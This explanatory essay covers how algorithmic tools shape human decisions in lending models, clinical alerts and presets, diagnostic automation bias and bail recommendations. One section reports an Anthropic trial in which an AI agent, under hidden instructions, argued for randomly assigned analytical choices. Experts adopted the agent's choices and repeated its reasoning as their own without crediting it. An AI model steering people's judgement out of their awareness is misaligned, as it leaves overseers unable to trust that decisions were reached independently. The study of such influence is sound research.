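|---|---|---|
| Model's approval rate after 10 rounds | 48.0% | 46.5% |
| Officers' own view after 10 rounds | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| Gap between them | 12.0 points | 7.0 points |
| Where the model ends up | 60% | 50% |

When the officers' judgement drifts, half of the original error becomes permanent. Yet their disagreement with the model shrinks faster than in the other office, so a manager tracking it might conclude that the model was improving more quickly. Eventually the officers and the model agree completely at 50 per cent, leaving nothing in the records to correct. If the officers had learned only from the model's decisions and shared its view from the start, the model would stay at 40 per cent.

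The calculation assumes the officers are right. If they were prejudiced against self-employed people and the model was not, giving their judgement more weight would put the prejudice into the next model faster. The loop also needs a model that learns from decisions, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that there is no loop if the choice of new training data doesn't depend on what people decided. Spain's VioGén and the Home Office's IPIC don't learn from their cases, so retraining can't explain any hardening there. But the loop can arise without anyone planning it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) notes that people hired to label training data might pass the work to another AI model.

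Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) analyse this kind of loop more generally in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*. In their model, if people who have the recommendation do better than the recommendation alone, each new model learns from improved decisions, and quality rises until it reaches a stable point. If they do worse, quality falls with each new model. There may be several stable points, some of them with poor quality.

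An organisation that scores a model by how well it matches staff decisions can't tell whether those decisions are getting better or worse. Sühr and colleagues give the example of a healthcare company that trains a model on doctors' diagnoses, both good and bad, and then tests it against the same diagnoses. Only an outside check, such as a second expert's opinion or a follow-up of the patients, would show whether the diagnoses were improving.

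Their experiment gives some reason for optimism. They asked 1,408 people to solve ten puzzles each, choosing items to get the most value within a weight limit, with recommendations of varying quality. People improved on recommendations of many quality levels, and the researchers estimated that repeated retraining would settle at about 92 per cent of the best possible value. Still, people sometimes submitted answers worse than the recommendation, even though the two were fairly easy to compare, and paying them for good answers made no difference. A caseworker has a harder job, because she can't add up the value of her decision and compare it with the tool's.

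### Predictions that change the outcome

In the loan example, the records missed whether an applicant would repay, which was a fixed fact. A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions *performative*. In their example, a bank estimates that a borrower is risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea to work on economic forecasting from 1928.

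Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the outcomes it helped produce gives the same model. They illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same mathematics can describe two groups of borrowers of equal size. If nobody made predictions, 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other would repay. Suppose each prediction moves the repayment rate further from 50 per cent, by a fifth of the gap between the prediction and 50 per cent.

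A model trained on the old data predicts that 70 per cent of the stronger group and 30 per cent of the weaker group will repay. Once the bank acts on these predictions, 74 and 26 per cent repay. The bank retrains the model, and the rates settle at 75 and 25 per cent. The predictions are now exactly right on average, so an auditor who compared them with the outcomes would pass the model. But the auditor couldn't tell from this comparison that the weaker group's repayment rate is 5 points lower than it would have been without the model.

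Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges on a single stable model if outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the way its errors are scored meets certain conditions. In one of their counterexamples, a high prediction makes the outcome low and vice versa, so each retrained model reverses the previous one's predictions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that when predictions strongly affect outcomes, a single stable model may not exist or may be very hard to compute.

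The people in the records may also respond to predictions differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the worst case, predictions come true in the sample the developer can see but fail in the wider population. An office that tested its tool only on past clients could therefore find strong support for predictions that would be wrong about new clients.

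### Anthropic's trial of coin-flip advice

Outcomes and training data matter most for tools that process many similar cases. For a single complex decision, an auditor would more likely read the reasons the person gave. In October 2026 Anthropic published *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, a randomised trial that tested how far such reasons can be trusted. According to the paper, people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence.

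In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 analysts experienced in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what causes what. Each analyst spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative, which had to decide whether to expand or end an advisory service for its members. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent but had not defined productivity.

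The analysts had to make four choices on the way to a recommendation, and a competent person could defend either option in each.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Changes before and after enrolment, compared with farms that did not enrol | Differences in level, adjusted statistically |
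| Farms covered | Those enrolled in the service | The whole membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count for more |

For each participant and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told it to make the best honest case for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. A fifth coin flip set the agent's preference on the final recommendation. None of the participants knew or guessed any of this.

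In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), participants chose the agent's side in 86 per cent of the analytical decisions, against 50 per cent by chance. This means an agent's support for an option raised the share of participants choosing it by 72 percentage points. When participants had already taken a side and the agent argued against it, they switched 60 per cent of the time.

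Participants often had no earlier view to change. The agent stated its preference first in 77 per cent of decisions, and in 39 per cent the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

Afterwards, most participants correctly remembered what they had chosen. But when Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two per cent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

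The effect on that recommendation is less certain. Recommendations differed by 17 points depending on whether the agent supported expanding or ending the service, but chance could plausibly explain the difference (p = 0.069). The earlier choices may have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips on the four analytical choices alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to expand or end the service, whereas always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61 per cent of the time. Such an influence is plausible because each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

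The trial used one task with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection against choosing an analysis to fit the results. They also told the agent to favour particular options, so an ordinary agent might have less influence. Without such instructions, the agent still favoured some options, picking the same five in 91 per cent of runs.

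The agent also seems to have made the work better and faster. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, gives these figures:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses with serious flaws in method or code | 55% | 6% |
| Median time | 90 minutes | 65 minutes |

The comparison group was small and probably not random. It consisted of 11 analysts who had chosen to work without AI, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), and they may have differed from the others in skill or care. Even so, the gap in serious flaws is large enough to give an employer good reason to want its analysts to use the agent.

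Experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. By contrast, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports that among 20 professionals doing a data-science test with an agent, experts more often broke the task down and scrutinised the agent's output, and so finished less of the task. People who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Both findings could hold, because expertise helps a person spot an invalid solution but helps less in choosing between two sound ones.

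### What an auditor would find in the file

An auditor reading one participant's file would find a decision to measure yield per hectare, a sensible argument for it, a respectable method, working code, and the name of a qualified analyst who regards the conclusion as hers. The auditor would reasonably conclude that a person had weighed the question and decided it, although a coin flip had very probably determined the choice.

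Neither option was a mistake, so a search for mistakes would not reveal this kind of influence, and the catch rate can't measure it. Herdağdelen and colleagues could detect it only because they had assigned the agent's preferences at random and could compare analysts whose agents had argued for opposite sides, a comparison that no single file contains.

An analyst on a single project can reasonably be persuaded by an agent's good argument, just as people often take advice from colleagues without crediting them. The trial can't separate participants who were convinced from those who merely went along. But most would probably have been just as content with the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way. Colleagues also have varied opinions, whereas an agent that nearly always prefers the same options would push every analyst in the same direction.

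If everyone in an office used that agent, almost every project might measure productivity per hectare. That would be a de facto rule, but each file would contain an analyst's own reasons for following it, so an auditor who read 50 files could mistake the agreement for a professional consensus. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such false consensus among teams that use the same model.

Interviewing the analysts would not settle the question either. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes from the trial that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. People had trouble recognising what influenced their judgement long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed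 both groups equally. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

Having analysts record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation would also improve the file, because an auditor could see from the dated note when an analyst had changed her mind. KIberblick also suggests recording which alternatives the agent proposed and which the person examined. The note would reveal less if the analyst had no view to write down, which the researchers suspect was often the case when the agent gave its recommendation first.

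## Clinical decision support: habits of dismissal and habits of acceptance

The analysts in Anthropic's trial mostly sided with the agent, but doctors reject most warnings from prescribing software. They are much more likely to accept the pre-filled orders and suggested diagnoses that hospital software provides. This record doesn't fit a simple story in which staff start out sceptical and gradually accept whatever the computer recommends.

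### Medication alerts

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice about a patient while they work. One common form is the medication alert. A doctor orders a drug, and a box appears warning that the patient is allergic to it or already takes something that interacts with it. The doctor can change the order or dismiss the alert.

In a 2018 study of hospital inpatients, Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode about 73 per cent of medication alerts, and that about 40 per cent of those overrides were inappropriate. Out of every 100 alerts, clinicians rightly dismissed about 44 and wrongly dismissed about 29. More recent papers give higher figures, but as upper limits rather than averages. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* (2024) puts overrides of drug-interaction alerts at up to 90 per cent,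 and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) notes that override rates can exceed 90 per cent.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested two explanations for why clinicians override so many alerts. One is overload, in which clinicians get too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. They used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and almost 1,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19 per cent of the reminders, and fewer than 1 per cent of drug alerts led to a change.

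The results supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10 per cent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. Some of the second decline is sensible, because a doctor who has already considered a reminder has little reason to consider it again.

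If extra reminders cause the fall in acceptance, adding more soon achieves nothing. Suppose a clinician who gets two reminders per visit accepts 30 per cent of them. With three she would accept 21 per cent, and with four about 15 per cent. She would then act on 0.60, 0.63 and 0.59 reminders per visit, so adding a fourth would leave patients slightly worse off. The median clinician in Ancker and colleagues' study already got 3.2 per visit. But the study compared different clinicians, and those who got more reminders may have differed in other ways.

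The researchers found no link between acceptance and the number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year. Those yearly totals don't measure how rushed a clinician was, so the result doesn't show that rushed clinicians check as carefully as others. A part-time doctor with a full waiting room, for example, can have few visits a year and very little time for each.

The evidence on desensitisation is mixed. Embi and Leonard, cited by Ancker and colleagues, ran a trial of alerts that asked doctors to consider patients for a clinical study. The response rate fell from about 50 to about 35 per cent over 36 weeks. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2016), a summary from the US government's patient safety site, links the decline to increasing exposure. Ancker and colleagues looked for the same pattern in six newly introduced reminders, using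 monthly figures for 46 clinicians, and did not find it. Doctors may tire sooner of alerts that mainly help researchers than of reminders about a patient's care.

Overrides also did not increase over time for a much rarer kind of alert, which warns that a patient's genes affect how the body processes certain common painkillers. According to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode between 34 and 40 per cent of these alerts each year from 2020 to 2024, with no clear trend. They overrode 60 per cent of the alerts about patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4 per cent (37 of 949) of the others. Dismissing alerts by reflex would not have produced that difference, although earlier use of a drug is not always a good reason to continue it.

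*Alert override as a habitual behavior* (Baysari, Tariq and colleagues, 2017) argues that where alerts are frequent, doctors commonly override them out of habit, with little conscious intention, when the alert box appears. Researchers who use the override rate to measure how useful alerts are assume that doctors read the alerts and judge them irrelevant, which Baysari and colleagues think is unlikely when doctors get too many.

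Timing data from Duke University's health system are consistent with this. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) covers 1.2 million pop-up alerts over 17 months, excluding drug-interaction alerts. Clinicians closed 67 per cent of the alerts for inpatients in under three seconds. When the system introduced a new alert about uncontrolled blood pressure, doctors spent a median of 10 seconds on it in each of the first two months and 6 seconds from the third month on, though they may have learned to read it faster. The researchers suspect that the interruptions bothered clinicians. The time was probably not the problem, because the median clinician spent less than a minute a month on all these alerts.

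A doctor who closes every alert unread is also, in effect, following a rule that her first order stands. A 90 per cent override rate could therefore reflect as little judgement as a 90 per cent acceptance rate.

### Which choice takes more work

With most medication alerts, the doctor's own order is the default. To follow the recommendation, she has to go back, find another drug or dose, and enter it. When the software fills in the order, the recommendation is the default, and she has to do extra work to order something else.

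The effort in the blame inequality can therefore count against following a recommendation, as with an alert, or against rejecting it, as with a pre-filled order. Suppose a doctor gives either mistake a weight of 1 and the extra work a weight of 0.3. She follows an alert only when she is more than 65 per cent sure that it is right, but accepts a pre-filled order whenever she is more than 35 per cent sure. If she thinks a recommendation is as likely to be right as wrong, she will dismiss it when it comes as an alert and accept it when it comes as a pre-filled order.

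A hospital in Shanghai made some alerts harder to dismiss than others. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 123,914 prescriptions that the hospital's software flagged in 2024. The software applies fixed rules, which its developers took from package inserts, clinical guidelines, expert consensus and past prescriptions.

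| Level of alert | To issue the prescription unchanged, the doctor had to | Flagged prescriptions | Share not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | do nothing more | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | write down a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | (not allowed) | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The hospital did not assign the levels at random, so the types of mistake probably differ between them. Doctors accepted the alert for 68 per cent of prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency but for only 1.7 per cent of those flagged because the drug did not suit the recorded condition. They may have been more willing to correct a slip in the dose than to abandon a deliberate choice of drug. Still, the jump from 1 to 54 per cent is so large that having to write a reason probably explains part of it. The researchers count every stopped prescription as a success, including any justified ones that doctors gave up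 to avoid typing a reason.

The Shanghai system also came close to making doctors ask permission. If a pharmacist was online when a doctor gave a reason for ignoring a warning, the prescription went to the pharmacist, who had 30 seconds to object before the hospital issued it. The doctor could overrule an objection by writing a second explanation. Pharmacists reviewed only 1,384 prescriptions in the year and disapproved of 220. Doctors accepted the pharmacist's decision in 160 cases and rejected it in 60, and the hospital issued 58 of those 60 prescriptions. Only the mandatory level took the decision away from doctors, under a written rule.

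Those rules had identifiable authors, who could change practice quickly. In April 2024 the hospital's pharmacists revised the permitted dose of mometasone furoate nasal spray for children aged 3 to 11. The software had been flagging two to four prescriptions a month for the wrong dose of the spray, and in May it flagged 3,022. Over the whole year, doctors dropped or changed 85 per cent of the prescriptions flagged for this reason. A mistake in the pharmacists' revision would have spread just as fast, but anyone who noticed it would have known whom to ask.

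### Preset drugs and quantities

A preset is a value, such as 30 tablets, that the software enters in an order before the doctor chooses one. The doctor can type over it.

*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of preset quantities for opioid painkillers at 32 primary care sites and 4 emergency departments in the Bronx. Half the sites got a preset of 10 tablets for new prescriptions. The others kept their old settings, typically 30 tablets or a blank.

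| Prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with the new preset | 38.3% | 54.1% |
| Sites with the old settings | 28.4% | 36.0% |

After adjusting for differences between the sites, Bachhuber and colleagues credit the new preset with a rise of 7.6 percentage points in the share of small prescriptions (95 per cent confidence interval 6.1 to 9.2). The effect had grown slightly 18 months later. The study found no significant increase in patients returning for more opioids. But about half of the total rise at the sites with the new preset would probably have happened anyway, because small prescriptions became more common everywhere.

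Studies without a comparison group can't separate the two. *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions* (Coppersmith, Sznol and colleagues, 2024) followed 191,379 operations at seven American hospitals that cut their default opioid prescription from 30 pills to 12 in May 2017. The average prescription fell from the equivalent of 32 oxycodone tablets in 2017 to 21 in 2021, and the share of patients who got a refill within 90 days stayed between 18 and 20 per cent.

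In 2021, however, only 24 per cent of the prescriptions were for exactly the preset amount, while 42 per cent were larger and 35 per cent smaller. The share of smaller prescriptions had nearly doubled, from 18 per cent, and the doctors who wrote them were not just accepting the preset. Some may have started from 12 and adjusted. Others were probably responding to growing concern about opioids, which the researchers acknowledge they could not measure.

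Doctors accept defaults most readily when they have little reason to care which option is chosen. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, made the generic version of a drug the default and required doctors to tick a box if they wanted the brand. It reported that generics rose immediately from 75 to 98 per cent of prescriptions. In a separate account of its first pilot, it found that the effect had lasted two and a half years. *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* (2025) reports that a new default for statins, which lower cholesterol, raised the share of 90-day prescriptions from 70.7 to 91.7 per cent.

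The statin preset also made treatment more equal. Before the change, doctors gave 90-day prescriptions less often to Black and Hispanic patients, people on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes), and people in poorer areas. Afterwards those gaps closed, except that Hispanic patients were still 6.9 percentage points behind non-Hispanic white patients, down from 19.9. So when doctors stop choosing case by case, they may overlook patients' circumstances, but they may also stop repeating an unfair pattern.

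How long a preset's effect lasts depends on whether the setting stays on. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, covers nine changes of preset, all of which altered what doctors ordered. The effects lasted in the three studies that collected data for a year or more. In another study, a hospital wanted doctors to order a platelet count after a blood transfusion. Doctors ordered one for 7 per cent of patients before the hospital made it the preset, 59.4 per cent while it was the preset, and 7.5 per cent after the hospital switched the preset off.

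In that study, a software preset kept doctors ordering platelet counts, and they stopped when the preset changed. They had evidently not come to believe in the tests or made a habit of ordering them. This makes practices that harden through presets easier to reverse than those that harden through training and staff turnover, provided someone knows the preset exists and has the authority to change it. The result might have been different after ten years, when many of the doctors would never have worked without the preset.

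Removing a preset makes doctors choose for themselves. In *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (2026), Lord, Walker and colleagues report that opioid prescribing fell in an emergency department after the department deleted the preset quantity for its most prescribed opioid. The study covered only that department and only four months on either side of the change. Bachhuber and colleagues report that two earlier studies of removing opioid presets had mixed results.

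### Suggested diagnoses

A preset quantity saves a doctor a few keystrokes, while a suggested diagnosis can save her much of the work of examining an image. She may follow the suggestion even when she would have got the answer right without it.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and classified each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

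| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled cases wrong. They averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to the Radiological Society of North America's report *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. The gap between the columns overstates the harm because correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the first column above what the radiologists would have achieved alone.

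In a British study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), 10 readers from the national breast screening programme examined 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, examined them again with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that the tool got wrong, including 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the tool.

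The readers did not always follow the tool. On 14 healthy cases in which it had wrongly marked something, they correctly cleared 39 per cent with its help and only 21 per cent without. A reader can inspect a mark and dismiss it, but when the tool misses a cancer there is no mark to inspect, and the reader may take that as a sign to move on. Eye-tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on the cancers the tool had missed, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

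This resembles the difference between alerts and presets. The readers could dismiss a mark, much as doctors dismiss an alert, but they tended to accept an apparently clear image as the final answer.

Whether such a tool does more good than harm depends on how often it misses a cancer. In the British study, readers' sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points for cancers the tool missed. Assuming it rises by 5 points for cancers the tool marks, the tool would help overall as long as it missed fewer than about 14 per cent of cancers. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, points to a study published in the same journal a week later, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards the level of breast specialists. Wrong suggestions are also likely to be rarer in practice than in these test sets, which improves the average result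 but could make each error harder to notice.

Other tests found weaker effects than the 2023 experiment. In a study from Milan, readers followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

Pathologists were even more resistant in Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues' *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). The 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a 10-second time limit.

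The AI made the pathologists' estimates more accurate on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum that one kind of DNA test needs. Of 560 assisted estimates, the pathologists moved 67 across this threshold to agree with the AI, and these changes did more harm than good: 38 went from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right.

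Those 38 cases give the study's automation bias rate of 7 per cent. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found 6 to 11 per cent. These rates are less reassuring than they sound next to the mammography results, because they measure something different. The 560 estimates include those in which the AI was right or the pathologist had been wrong from the start, so there was no correct answer to lose. On the other hand, some of the 38 might have changed without any AI, because people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice. No group repeated the task unaided, so there is no way to tell how many.

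A pathologist can also move towards a suggestion without adopting it. Rosbach and colleagues estimated that pathologists' first estimates had a weight of 0.55 in their final answers, and the AI's estimates a weight of 0.44. For example, a pathologist who first estimated 20 per cent and then saw the AI propose 40 would end up at roughly 0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40, or about 29 per cent. The AI's figure would have moved her across the 25 per cent line, but an override log would record a disagreement because she rejected that figure.

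Time pressure increased the weight pathologists gave the AI's advice from 0.41 to 0.48. Harmful reversals were no more frequent, with 19 in each condition, but the average error in those cases grew from 19 to 28 percentage points. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a hospital should not treat a doctor's confidence in an AI-assisted diagnosis as a sign that she reached it independently.

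### When the AI gets worse

In these experiments the tool's accuracy stayed roughly constant or changed only once. A trial published in npj Digital Medicine on 13 November 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, lowered the accuracy in steps. Neely (2026) summarises the results in *A human in the loop is not a control*. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system that helped them classify heart sounds. The system was right 90 per cent of the time at first, then 60 per cent, then 50 per cent, and finally never.

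The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. In the final stage, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues. This may have made the cases themselves harder, so the AI's wrong answers may not explain the whole fall.

Some of the physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer. Deciding first had reduced reliance on wrong advice in earlier experiments with other tasks, but it brought no improvement here. In the final stage, these physicians were right 52 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 48 physicians in the trial, chance could account for some of that gap. The mismatched cues may also have led the physicians who decided first to wrong answers, which they then stuck to.

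Neely notes that 38 per cent of the participants were still in training, that they performed a single laboratory task, and that AI systems usually fail less abruptly. A gradual decline would probably be harder to notice. The difficulty may extend beyond heart sounds, since Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, conclude that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

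In the final stage the AI was always wrong, so the physicians could be right only by rejecting its answer, and they must have rejected at least 58 per cent of its answers. Yet only 6 of the 48 physicians (12.5 per cent) volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly. Most of them corrected the AI case by case without concluding that it had broken down. A hospital that relied on its doctors to report a failing tool might hear from very few of them, even if they were overriding it every day.

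## Bail and sentencing: recommendations that judges often ignored

Kentucky's legislature wrote a recommendation into the state's bail law in 2011, but judges still departed from it more often than not. Courts elsewhere in the United States have treated similar recommendations much the same way.

### From a score to a recommendation

Bail is the set of conditions on which an arrested person may leave jail before trial. Often the main condition is posting money. Many American courts use a risk assessment instrument to help judges set bail or choose a sentence. Most of these instruments are checklists that assign points for a person's record, current charge and sometimes job or housing. The points add up to a score, and cutoffs turn the score into a level such as low, moderate or high. A score usually only ranks people by risk and doesn't give the chance that a particular person will offend.

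A recommendation adds a judgement about what should happen to people at each predicted level of risk, so the same predictions can support different policies. Kentucky's instrument had a maximum of 24 points, and the legislature recommended release without money bail for everyone who scored below 14. That covered 90 per cent of cases, although judges had been granting such terms in only 32 per cent. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that a cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges already did. A cutoff of 2 would have been stricter than their existing practice.

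| | Kentucky bail, from June 2011 | Bail in a mid-Atlantic city, 2016–2020 | Virginia sentencing, from 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the instrument predicts | Missing court or being rearrested before trial | The same two things, scored separately | A new felony conviction within three years |
| What the judge gets | A level: low, moderate or high | Two scores from 1 to 6 and the facts behind them | A ticked or empty box, with the points on a later page |
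| Recommendation | No money bail at low or moderate risk | Detain if the rearrest score is 6, otherwise release | Divert from prison or jail if the score is below a cutoff |
| Share of assessed cases with the lenient recommendation | 90% | 84% | About 25% intended |

### Kentucky's presumption against money bail

In Kentucky, a pretrial officer employed by the court interviewed each defendant, calculated the score and phoned a judge within 24 hours of the person's arrival in jail. The judge heard about the arrest and the defendant and decided within a few minutes. The new law, which took effect on 8 June 2011, made the risk level a compulsory part of that call and created the presumption against money bail. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but according to Albright a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

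A policy brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compares what happened after the law with what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendation. Before the law, 63 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants got out of jail before trial. Full compliance would have raised the rate to 100 per cent. It rose to 67 per cent, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its starting point.

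Judges changed the terms of release more than the rate of release. According to The Intercept (2020), Stevenson's research found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 points in the months after the law. The two figures differ because many defendants who face money bail pay it. Waiving money bail for someone who would have paid it helps that person but doesn't change the release rate. If both figures covered the same defendants, about 9 of every 13 people spared money bail would have been released anyway.

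The shift away from money bail also faded, though more slowly. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial change had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Part of the shift still outlasted the rise in releases, which could happen if, for example, judges set higher sums for the defendants who still had to pay.

The statewide averages combine judges who behaved very differently. Some granted release without money bail to more than 70 per cent of their low- and moderate-risk defendants, and others to almost none. The median judge did so for 37 per cent, departing from the presumption in favour of such release about two thirds of the time. A judge who demands money from nearly everyone is in effect following her own rule, which predates the presumption.

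The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* describes large differences between counties in who stays in jail before trial, and reports that nearly 60 per cent of cases were subject to money bail. These differences make statewide racial disparities harder to interpret. If judges in mostly white counties relax their bail practices more than judges elsewhere, the statewide gap between white and Black defendants widens even if every judge treats both groups alike. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention after accounting for regional trends.

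### The effect of the recommendation alone

When a court introduces a score and a recommendation together, researchers can't easily tell which of them changed judges' decisions. Albright could separate the two in Kentucky because the state calculated risk in the same way from March 2011 to June 2013, but a law added the recommendation only in June 2011, and only for scores below 14. She used about 131,000 cases from that period, leaving out offences for which the same law required police to stop making arrests.

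Her simplest comparison uses the fact that the advice changed for defendants who scored below 14 but not for those who scored 14 or more. Bail without money became 15 percentage points more common in the lower-scoring group relative to the higher-scoring one, an increase of about half from the starting rate of 31 per cent.

She also looked at defendants on either side of the cutoff, whose risk was nearly the same.

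| Gap in bail without money between those just below and just above 14 points | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Before the law | 6.5 |
| After the law | 12.7 |
| Difference | 6.2 |

A gap existed before the law because judges heard "moderate" for people just below the cutoff and "high" for people just above it, and because those just above it more often had an earlier felony conviction. Both differences remained after the law, so subtracting the old gap from the new one removes their influence and leaves the effect of the recommendation.

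Before June 2011 officers and judges could leave the risk level out of the call, so the law may have changed how often judges heard the prediction as well as adding advice. To separate the two, Albright looked at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The label had about 80 per cent as much effect there before the law as after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about four cases out of five. Correcting for the rest leaves the recommendation with an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Judges granted bail without money to only 16 per cent of defendants just above the cutoff where the recommendation changes, so the recommendation made such bail 30 to 40 per cent more likely in these marginal cases.

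The most informative group was defendants with minor charges and no risk factors. Any judge could tell without a label that they were low risk, yet their rate of non-monetary bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the penalty judges face for lenient mistakes. In her model, a judge who sets money bail bears a penalty if the defendant stays in jail, but she is blamed for an offence after release only if she required no money. Suppose that the penalty for keeping someone in jail is 1 and the blame for a lenient decision that turns out badly is 5. If half of the people who face money bail can't pay, setting it carries an average penalty of 0.5, so the judge will forgo it only when the risk is below 10 per cent. If she can point to the legislature's recommendation and this halves the blame, the limit rises to 20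 per cent, even though her estimate of the risk hasn't changed. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the recommendation also changes the penalty for being wrong, by adding to it when the mistake goes against advice.

Albright's results show that recommendations influence judges by more than the information they provide. They are weaker evidence that blame explains the effect, because some judges may have changed their practice just because they thought they should respect a statute. Albright supports the blame explanation with anecdotes, such as New York judges saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

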